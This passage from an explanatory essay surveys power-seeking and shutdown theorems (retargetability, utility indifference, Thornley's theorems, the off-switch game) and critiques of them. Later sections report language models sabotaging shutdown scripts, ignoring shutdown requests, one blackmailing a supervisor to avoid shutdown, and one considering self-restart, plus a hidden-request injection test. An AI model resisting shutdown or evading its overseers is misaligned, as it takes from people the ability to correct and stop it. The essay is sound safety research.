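The theorem requires more than a target set, because the system must have a target that we can permute. A ball in a valley rolls reliably towards the bottom, but it has no such target, so the theorem does not apply to it. We could treat the shape of the valley as a parameter, but we would then be comparing different valleys.

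The robot must also be competent at enough of its targets. Suppose it can find only the first bay, and it breaks down and shuts off whenever we select one of the other three. Four of the five settings now favour shutdown, so the robot is no longer retargetable from shutdown to staying on.

### Training as the adjustable part

A trained neural network may have no setting that changes its goal, but its developers chose a reward function before they trained it. Turner and Tadepalli therefore attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the policies it produces. Their result concerns the policies that training would produce under most reward functions, which may not include the one the developers used.

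Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the agent can reach other rooms and collect more combinations of items. For a maximiser, the ratio n is the number of possible screens that require leaving the first room divided by the number that do not, rounded down.

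The argument about trained agents uses a simpler reward, which adds a fixed amount for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room under any such reward, so it is not retargetable away from that room.

Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or a key. An agent that leaves can also finish with a sword, or with both. Turner and Tadepalli give every item a different positive value and assume that if the sword is worth more than the key, the algorithm learns to fetch the sword. So if training produces an agent that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values produces an agent that leaves. Since the same swap works for every reward setting that produces an agent that stays, the training process is simply retargetable,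 and at least as many reward settings in each orbit produce agents that leave as produce agents that stay.

A perfect maximiser would always leave, because a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone. The argument is therefore useful only for imperfect learners, and for them it depends on the assumption about fetching the sword. Turner and Tadepalli do not prove this assumption for any deep-learning algorithm. They do prove that a much simpler learner, which tries the game's five opening moves, estimates their rewards and settles on the best, is 4-retargetable from any one move to the other four.

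They expect algorithms to become more retargetable as they improve, because a method that can train an agent for many different tasks is more useful. They also suggest that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, but label this as speculation. In 2022 they thought it safe to train an agent on a task because agents could not yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes, but this reason would no longer hold if agents could learn them.

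Turner has since become more critical of this work. Rewards change a network during training, but the trained network need not pursue reward, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge. Turner now thinks that the 2021 paper badly confused reward's role in training with the trained network's goal, and that the 2022 paper does so less. Turner still finds the theorems interesting, but has conceded to an early critic that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all.

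These reservations weaken the retargetability result less than they weaken the earlier one. We can find out whether changing a network's reward changes where the network ends up without knowing whether it pursues its reward. Developers could test this in simulation by training agents on swapped rewards and checking whether their behaviour swaps too. Such tests would not show whether the pattern holds in situations outside the simulation.

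### A count is not a probability

The warehouse robot's chance of staying on depends on how often people use each setting. Four of its five targets favour staying on, but that does not make the chance 80%. If the staff set the dial to "shut down" every evening, the robot will be off on most nights.

The ratio also depends on how we represent the parameter. Turner and Tadepalli describe a Pac-Man whose behaviour depends on a number from 1 to 6, and who goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings lead Pac-Man to fruit, compared with four of six for the maximiser, although the three outcomes are the same.

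The result can reverse if we assign rewards to moves instead of states. Suppose an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless its first move is down. If we assign rewards to the five possible first moves, most permutations of the rewards favour one of the other four, and the agent dies. Most permutations favour going down if we instead assign rewards to the states the agent ends up in, because a living agent can reach more of them. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

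The count also changes if we divide the outcomes more finely. Suppose the warehouse robot's standby light can be any of ten colours when the robot shuts down, and we give the dial a position for each. There are now fourteen end states, and as long as the robot reaches its target more than half the time, ten of the settings favour shutting down.

Thorstad uses the same idea against the 2021 theorem. In this version, engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

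Anyone who accepts this conclusion has an easy way to make agents harmless, so the threat is not what Thorstad calls durable. It is more natural to reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally and treat Dreamland much like being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that accepting it means abandoning the method of counting. If adding a thousand states to Dreamland does not make the agent more likely to go there, we cannot infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

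This objection seems right for reward functions in general. A physical dial is a partial exception because its positions are a fact about the machine, and describing the standby light in more detail does not add positions to the dial. But we would still need to know which positions people choose.

"Most settings favour" does not always give a consistent ranking either. Suppose a dial has three settings, which produce outcomes X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

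| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two of the three settings make X more likely than Y, two make Y more likely than Z, and two make Z more likely than X. The company board's majority votes formed the same cycle.

### From permuted goals to actual ones

Thorstad's most general objection is that permutations of an agent's goals are "motivationally inert", because the agent acts on the goals it has. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most permutations of those values would lead it to stay on.

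Thorstad rejects the reply that the agent might easily have ended up with one of the permuted versions of its values. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the permutations of these values favour robbing her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime. But Thorstad has not become any more likely to commit one, because upbringing and moral learning do not produce values at random.

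This objection applies equally to the 2022 theorem, which also counts over orbits. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, but the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices.

The definition of n-retargetability can take some of this into account, because Θ need not include every permutation. If the warehouse dial offers only "shut down" and the first bay, the count is one against one. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár go further and consider only goals that are compatible with an agent's training. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* points out that this replaces one idealisation with another, since we still have to assume that the agent learns some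 goal from the set.

Counting is most informative where training did not affect the choice, as when nobody pressed the delivery robot's switch during testing. Even then, robots that obey the switch and robots that ignore it need not be equally common, because one behaviour may be easier to learn.

Thorstad also objects that the power-seeking argument shifts between three different claims: that power helps with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The 2021 theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do both in order to save the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

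Most of the warehouse robot's settings favour ending the shift in a bay, but we have not described anyone trying to stop it. We would need further premises, such as those of the shutdown-button theorems, to conclude that it would resist someone who tried to switch it off.

### What expected utility adds

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, keeps the expected-utility assumption and gets stronger conclusions from it. Tarsney adopts the assumption as the standard account of instrumental rationality, and does not think that optimisation must produce maximisers. In the paper's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree, and each position gives it access to a set of lotteries over final outcomes.

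Tarsney's "random agent" draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a function is, no region of possible functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways:

| How X gives more power than Y | What a random agent does |
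|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | It is more likely to choose X |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside the set that X offers | It chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others | It is at least as likely to choose X |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside the set that X offers | It is more likely to choose X |

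The second case might arise if X comes with extra money or computing power that would help with any goal. Whatever lottery the agent would choose at Y, it can do better at X by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This step relies on expected utility, which such a shift always raises. A satisficer that can already reach its threshold at Y has no reason to prefer X.

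In the third case, extra options may make no difference. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns Y's only lottery into the first of X's two. But the agent chooses Y whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and X when it prefers outcome 2, so it is equally likely to choose either.

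We can also use expected utility to calculate how much risk an agent will take to gain power. Suppose the best expected utility available at Y is 0.5 and the best at X is 0.9, but the agent can get to X only by running a risk p of an outcome worth 0. It will take the risk if 0.9 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.5, so for any p below about 0.44. We can't calculate such a figure from the retargetability theorem. It shows that four of the warehouse robot's targets favour staying on, but not whether the robot would risk a collision to stay on.

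Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. At one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. At another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position gives more useful power depends on which kind of agent is more common, and the three conditions on random agents do not determine which is.

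The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, and being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be more predictable if an AI has a real chance of near-total control. The theory is much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

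Instead of a distribution over goals, *The Veto Variable* uses premises about persistence and assumes that the agent sees no value in being overridden as a way to correct its mistakes. But it also assumes all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so its conclusion does not extend to the warehouse robot, for which we have only a dial and a set of probabilities.

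## Theorems on why agents resist or seek shutdown

The shutdown theorems concern an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. They give conditions under which the agent will try to prevent or cause the press.

### Paying an agent not to care

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of trouble. A clever AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

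Soares and colleagues tried this in a model where the agent acts, sees whether its programmers press the shutdown button, and acts again. One utility function scores its ordinary work and another scores shutting down. The obvious design uses the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does, but it is hard to decide how much shutting down should be worth.

Suppose our delivery robot expects 10 units of utility from its work if nobody presses the button, and c units from shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 0.5. The robot can hide the button, which reduces this chance to 0.1 but also reduces the utility of its work to 9. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and hiding it has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the robot hides the button if c is below 7.75. It can also provoke people into pressing the button, which raises the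 chance to 0.9 and again reduces the utility of its work to 9. It does this if c is above 10.25. The less utility the robot loses by manipulating the button, the closer c has to be to 10 for the robot to leave it alone.

Even a well-chosen c would soon be out of date. If the robot finds a faster van and now expects 20 units from its work, it has a reason to hide the button again. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to the utility of shutting down, which depends on the agent's first action a:

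f(a) = (expected work utility after a if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility after a if somebody presses).

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

One fault of this design is that it gives the agent no reason to keep the machines it builds shutdownable. Suppose the agent is writing control software for a crane, and making the crane obey the shutdown button would take one extra second. The agent will not spend that second, however low a runaway crane scores on the shutdown utility function, because the correction makes up for any loss after a press.

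The other fault appears when a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. It behaves as if the button will never be pressed, and as if arranging a press after tails could stop the coin from landing tails.

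Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. The crane problem looked harder to them because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that their results follow straightforwardly from expected-utility maximisation. A steering system may not have the expected utilities that the correction compares.

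### Six conditions instead of a utility function

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems about agents that have preferences over lotteries but need not be expected-utility maximisers. The theorems also cover agents that merely act as if they know and want things.

The First Theorem is about a "shutdown-influencing state", in which an agent has three actions. Suppose our robot thinks the probability that someone will press its button is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone (Leave), 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press (Prevent) and 0.9 if it tries to cause one (Cause). The actions change nothing else, so if nobody presses the button, the robot has the same afternoon whichever action it took.

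The theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts which lottery it would choose or receive at the next step, for each action it could take now and each state that could follow. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
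3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it took in shutdown-influencing states.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between parts of a lottery makes no difference to the agent if it is indifferent between those parts. For example, if it is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
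5. **Transitivity.** If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one. He then proves that an agent in a shutdown-influencing state will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the unpressed outcome to the pressed one, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

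To see how the proof works, suppose the robot would rather spend the afternoon delivering parcels (U) than be shut down (P). By Backward Induction, it treats its three actions as lotteries:

- Leave gives 0.5P + 0.5U.
- Prevent gives 0.1P + 0.9U.
- Cause gives 0.9P + 0.1U.

Strictly, there are three versions of U and three of P, because each trajectory includes the action that led to it. The third and fourth conditions make the robot indifferent between the three versions of U, and between the three versions of P. So, by Transitivity, if the robot prefers one version of U to the matching version of P, it prefers every version of U to the matching version of P.

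Leave gives a 0.5 chance of one version of U and otherwise a version of P. By Better Chances, the robot prefers a lottery that raises the chance of this U to 0.9. The fourth condition makes it indifferent between that lottery and the one Prevent gives, so by Transitivity it prefers Prevent to Leave. The same steps show that it prefers Prevent to Cause, so it chooses Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, the same argument shows that it chooses Cause. Option Set Independence lets us compare lotteries two at a time throughout.

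The proof does not depend on how much better U is than P, so it needs no utilities. It also does not use continuity or completeness. But the robot must rank lotteries and choose according to that ranking.

If the robot has no preference between U and P, neither part of the theorem applies. The conditions then imply that it has no preference among the three actions, so it might leave the button alone or pick Prevent at random. To be sure that it leaves the button alone, we need a further condition, such as a drawback to manipulation that the robot would rather avoid.

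*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes using the case where the agent prefers P. An AI that wants to be shut down and can reach its own off button will press it, which would work as a tripwire if the AI escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had warned that if such an AI cannot press the button itself, it might do harm to make people press it. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it seems.

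### How often can an agent have no preference?

The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack a preference about shutdown. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it will prefer any improved version of X to Y, and prefer Y to any worsened version of X. The same holds with X and Y swapped. By Completeness, an agent with no preference between X and Y is exactly indifferent between them, so by Transitivity it ranks any third option the same way against both.

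Thornley applies this to an agent trained to discover facts. It can finish with between 0 and 5 facts, after either a short trajectory or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer between trajectories of the same length. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long one, because no two long ones are equally good. So the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30. If its shutdown button affects which trajectory it gets, then by the First Theorem it will often have a reason to interfere with the button.

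Agents with Armstrong's correction term escape this result because, as Thornley points out, they violate Option Set Independence. But they still have the faults that Soares and colleagues found. Agents can also escape the result by violating Completeness, which is the approach Thornley has pursued in later work.

### What a patient agent will give up

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button. A real robot would lose time and energy, but the Third Theorem suggests that this loss is often not enough to deter it.

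This theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It uses a number to represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. It also assumes Pareto Indifference, meaning the agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same numbers at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. Finally, it assumes the agent is patient, meaning it will accept less at one step for a big enough gain later, and turn down more at one step to avoid a big enough loss later.

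Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 than 50 facts at step 1 and nothing at step 2. Suppose also that an extra step without discoveries makes no difference to it. Then, if it finds 50 facts at step 1, it is indifferent between shutting down at step 2 and finding nothing at step 2 before shutting down at step 3. By Transitivity, it prefers finding nothing and then 101 facts to finding 50 facts and shutting down at step 2, so it would give up 50 facts to keep working for another step.

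The general proof compares two trajectories that are the same until one ends in shutdown and the other continues. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. If it prefers to continue, it will accept an earlier loss in return for an even better continuation. If it prefers to shut down, it will give up an earlier gain to avoid an even worse continuation. If it is indifferent, it will make both trades. A more patient agent will give up more for a given later gain, or to avoid a given later loss.

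The theorem compares whole trajectories and does not address whether an agent would spend resources to hide the button. Thornley says only that it "suggests" agents would be willing to do this. This inference is plausible, but it depends on what the agent can do and what it believes would work. Thornley also considers training impatient agents, which would give up less to affect the button but would also be less useful, because most valuable work requires sacrifices now for gains later.

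We could instead train an agent to dislike tampering, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts we could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the person who wants to press it, or make a copy of itself that ignores it. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity. The Third Theorem makes both worries more serious, because a patient agent may sacrifice a lot to find a method its training did not cover.

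### Do steering systems meet the conditions?

A tendency to reach a target set does not guarantee any of these conditions. The table lists what might support each one.

| Condition | What might support it in a steering system |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence, Transitivity | Choices that stay consistent when the available options change |
| Backward Induction | A world model that the system uses when it chooses |
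| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | A target that depends on where the system ends up, and not on how it gets there |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Exact ties between outcomes, which carry over to gambles |
| Better Chances | Reliably taking the likelier route to the target |
| Completeness | A ranking of outcomes that the system never brings about |
| Pareto Indifference, patience | Preferences between successes of different sizes at different times |

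We could supply most of these ourselves by again valuing success at 1 and failure at 0, but the Second Theorem then has less force. If the fact-finding agent's target is to find at least three facts, it ranks finding three, four or five facts equally. Of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories, 9 contain two successes and 9 contain two failures, so the agent lacks a preference in 18 pairs, compared with at most 6 before.

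An agent can also steer toward a target without satisfying Better Chances. A robot that takes a route with a 90% chance of reaching its target, when a route with a 95% chance is available, violates either Better Chances or the assumption that its choices follow its preferences. It is still competent, though, and we can replace both assumptions with a measure of its competence.

Suppose the robot delivers its parcel if and only if it stays on. Its chance of success is 0.5 if it chooses Leave, 0.9 if it chooses Prevent and 0.1 if it chooses Cause. Leave falls 44% short of the best chance, so a robot that never falls more than 40% short and does not randomise must choose Prevent. A robot that randomises but never falls more than 5% short must choose Prevent at least 88% of the time. These limits on the shortfall are regret bounds like the one in the theorem that derives world models from competence,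 applied to a choice about the button.

This argument does not need preferences between lotteries, but its premises are demanding. The robot must be competent in situations where it can interfere with its button, and tests on ordinary deliveries do not show that it is. As before, the target must also exclude the robot being off after the button is pressed.

Backward Induction is often harder to justify, because a system with a world model may not use that model to look ahead. But the competence argument does not require foresight either. A robot could learn by trial and error to hide its shutdown button, if hiding it during training led to more deliveries.

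*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a LessWrong post, shows how we might detect a failure of Completeness from an agent's behaviour. Suppose our robot will spend resources to deliver two parcels instead of one. We also want it to refuse to spend resources to swap either outcome for shutdown, or shutdown for either outcome. If it refused because it ranked the outcomes exactly equal, one parcel and two parcels would both be equal to shutdown, and so to each other. But the robot prefers two, so any transitive ranking that fits its behaviour must leave at least one pair of outcomes unranked.

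The prices in this test have to be small, because otherwise a robot with a utility function can appear to have a preferential gap. Suppose the robot values one parcel at 1, shutdown at 1.5 and two parcels at 2, and every swap costs 0.6. It will pay to go from one parcel to two, but it will refuse the other swaps because none gains it more than 0.5.

### Four actions that rule each other out

Another result from LessWrong, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, applies more widely than it first appears. It combines two conditions on how an agent should treat an event, such as its own shutdown. Both refer to a utility function U that describes the work we want done.

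- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers that action.

The second condition is meant to stop the agent from paying to change the event's probability. To see why the two conditions conflict, suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a little extra to carry a bet against the country he visits.

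| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go north, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go north, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go south, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go south, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, since the courier goes north either way and NS has the better odds. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, because SS is better whoever wins. The same reasoning requires it to prefer SN to SS and NN to SN, so its preferences form a cycle.

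The post concludes that no agent can satisfy both conditions without circular preferences. We can drop the assumption that the agent has preferences by restating the conditions as rules for behaviour. A system must then never take an action when either condition favours another available action. This forbids all four actions, so a system that takes any of them breaks a rule. The argument also covers steering systems, because U can be our own measure of the work, whether or not the system maximises it.

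The utility-indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues breaks the first rule. Suppose it can bet on whether its shutdown button will be pressed, and the bet cannot affect whether anyone presses it. The agent will accept a bet that wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does, even if a press is almost certain, because it acts as though the chance of a press is zero.

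It is less clear that we should want both conditions. A commenter imagined an AI that can improve human intelligence either through careful research or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Nobody will press the button in either case. If the virus works sooner, the sane pure bets condition favours it, even though the virus takes away people's ability to correct the AI. The proof rules out one combination of requirements, so we can still look for a safe system that breaks one of them in a limited way.

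### What if someone asks the agent to shut down?

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem but doubts that it shows what an agent would do when people want it to stop, because in the theorem's set-up nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Its unconditional preference is to eat, but its preference conditional on being told to stop is to drop the thing.

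Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step, at which a human may request a shutdown. The request may change the agent's behaviour by giving it evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose the robot values a day's work at 10, being off at 0 and a disaster at −1,000. If the request convinces it that the chance of disaster is above about 1%, it will prefer to be off. The agent may also care about the request itself, and so be unwilling to tamper with the button once asked to stop. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the theorem no longer applies.

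Thornley's framework can accommodate the first change, because we can apply the First Theorem again after the request, using the robot's new beliefs. If the robot now prefers to be off, it will choose Cause and help to shut itself down. If it still prefers to stay on, it will choose Prevent, as before. The theorem does not establish which outcome is more likely.

Before anyone makes a request, the agent may foresee that a request would lead it to shut down. If it currently prefers to keep working, it might try to stop people from asking. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem forbids this, but in Thorstad's model the request comes before the agent can interfere. Whether the agent would interfere depends on whether it prefers to have the information that a request carries.

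Thornley's doubts about training agents to dislike tampering also apply to the second change, because an agent's respect for requests might be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad replies that we need to train this specific aversion only if agents would otherwise be disposed to ignore people and cause catastrophes. An agent can fail to do everything we want without being that indifferent to us. This seems a fair criticism of arguments that infer human extinction directly from the theorem. But Thornley's shutdown problem also includes ordinary cases, in which a request may come with little sign of danger and finishing a task may seem more important to the agent.

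For a steering system, a conditional preference amounts to a conditional target, such as "parcel delivered, or robot off after a request". We can only find out whether a system has such a target by making the request and observing how the system responds.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Language models are a natural test case because nobody knows whether any utility function describes them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

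According to Thorstad's account of the published paper, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over the current task. When the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

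*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports earlier trials in which o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when it was. Claude and Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown under the same conditions. Models also resisted shutdown more when they learned that nobody would ever run them again.

Google DeepMind researchers studied the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that the team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or that a more capable system would replace them.

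These results fit a system that steers towards finishing a task, treats shutdown as an obstacle, and can change its target when instructed. They are weaker evidence for a general drive to survive. They also concern one artificial task and models now more than a year old.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models in a wider range of settings in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, then asked seven models to respond. The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions with real developers.

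The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and another test in which they hid unauthorised shutdown requests in the files the agents were reading. In this last test, it was a mistake for an agent to stop. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
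| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Refusing to stop can be sensible when a model has no way to check whether a shutdown request is genuine. Fable 5 often ignored genuine requests, but it also ignored nearly all the hidden ones. On the command-line tasks with the signature check, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures). In another 22% of failures, models put the task first. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about its source does not explain all the failures. Kimi K3 took a shutdown request about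 its token budget as a reason to finish quickly.

These experiments don't directly test Thornley's theorems. *ShutdownMod* measures what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that tricked its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. Schlatter's experiment comes closer, because the models could interfere with a shutdown they had learned about in advance. To test the Third Theorem, researchers could vary how much of its task a model must give up to interfere, and see how much it will give up.

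Agents can also act before a shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a milder case from real use. An internal OpenAI model that was assisting a researcher read in a chat channel that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key and moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but said that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.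 The model did not stop anyone from shutting down the old instance but, as with the crane, the harder problem is whether people can still shut down what the agent leaves running.

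## The off-switch game and agents that do not value information

Thornley's theorems are about agents that prefer one outcome of a button press to the other. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. The paper proves that such an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a press is evidence that the agent was about to make a mistake. Stuart Russell, a co-author, regards the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI.

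### A robot that asks first

The robot in the game is considering one action and has three options. It can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility 0. The robot gets the same payoff as the human but has only a probability distribution over U. The human knows U and lets the robot go ahead unless U is negative.

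In Russell's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, and her average utility in those cases is 30. Otherwise she gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

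In general, deferring gains the robot

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The theorem states that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U might be above zero and might be below it. This holds even for a very confident robot, though the gain may be tiny. If Rob thinks Alice's utility is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

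A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide. If it also thinks the human might decide wrongly, waiting is worse than deciding for itself. The result also depends on the human's decision being connected with U. If the robot were as likely to be switched off before a good action as before a bad one, as in a power cut caused by lightning, waiting would never be better than the better of its other two options.

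### How much of this needs expected utility?

The theorem holds under a weaker assumption than expected-utility maximisation. If the hotel is worth −15 to Alice, asking gives her 0, booking gives her −15 and doing nothing gives her 0. If it is worth 25, asking and booking both give her 25. Whatever U is, asking is at least as good for her as either alternative. An agent will therefore defer if it always picks an option that is sometimes better than the others and never worse. Many agents that do not maximise expected utility choose this way.

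But the shortcut works only if Alice is never wrong about the hotel and Rob never mishears her. People often have to approve a plan without knowing how it will turn out, and then asking them can lead to a worse result than not asking. The robot must weigh the cases where asking helps against those where it hurts, so whether it asks depends on how it weighs them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a well-known theorem about the value of information, which covers this harder situation.

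### Good's theorem

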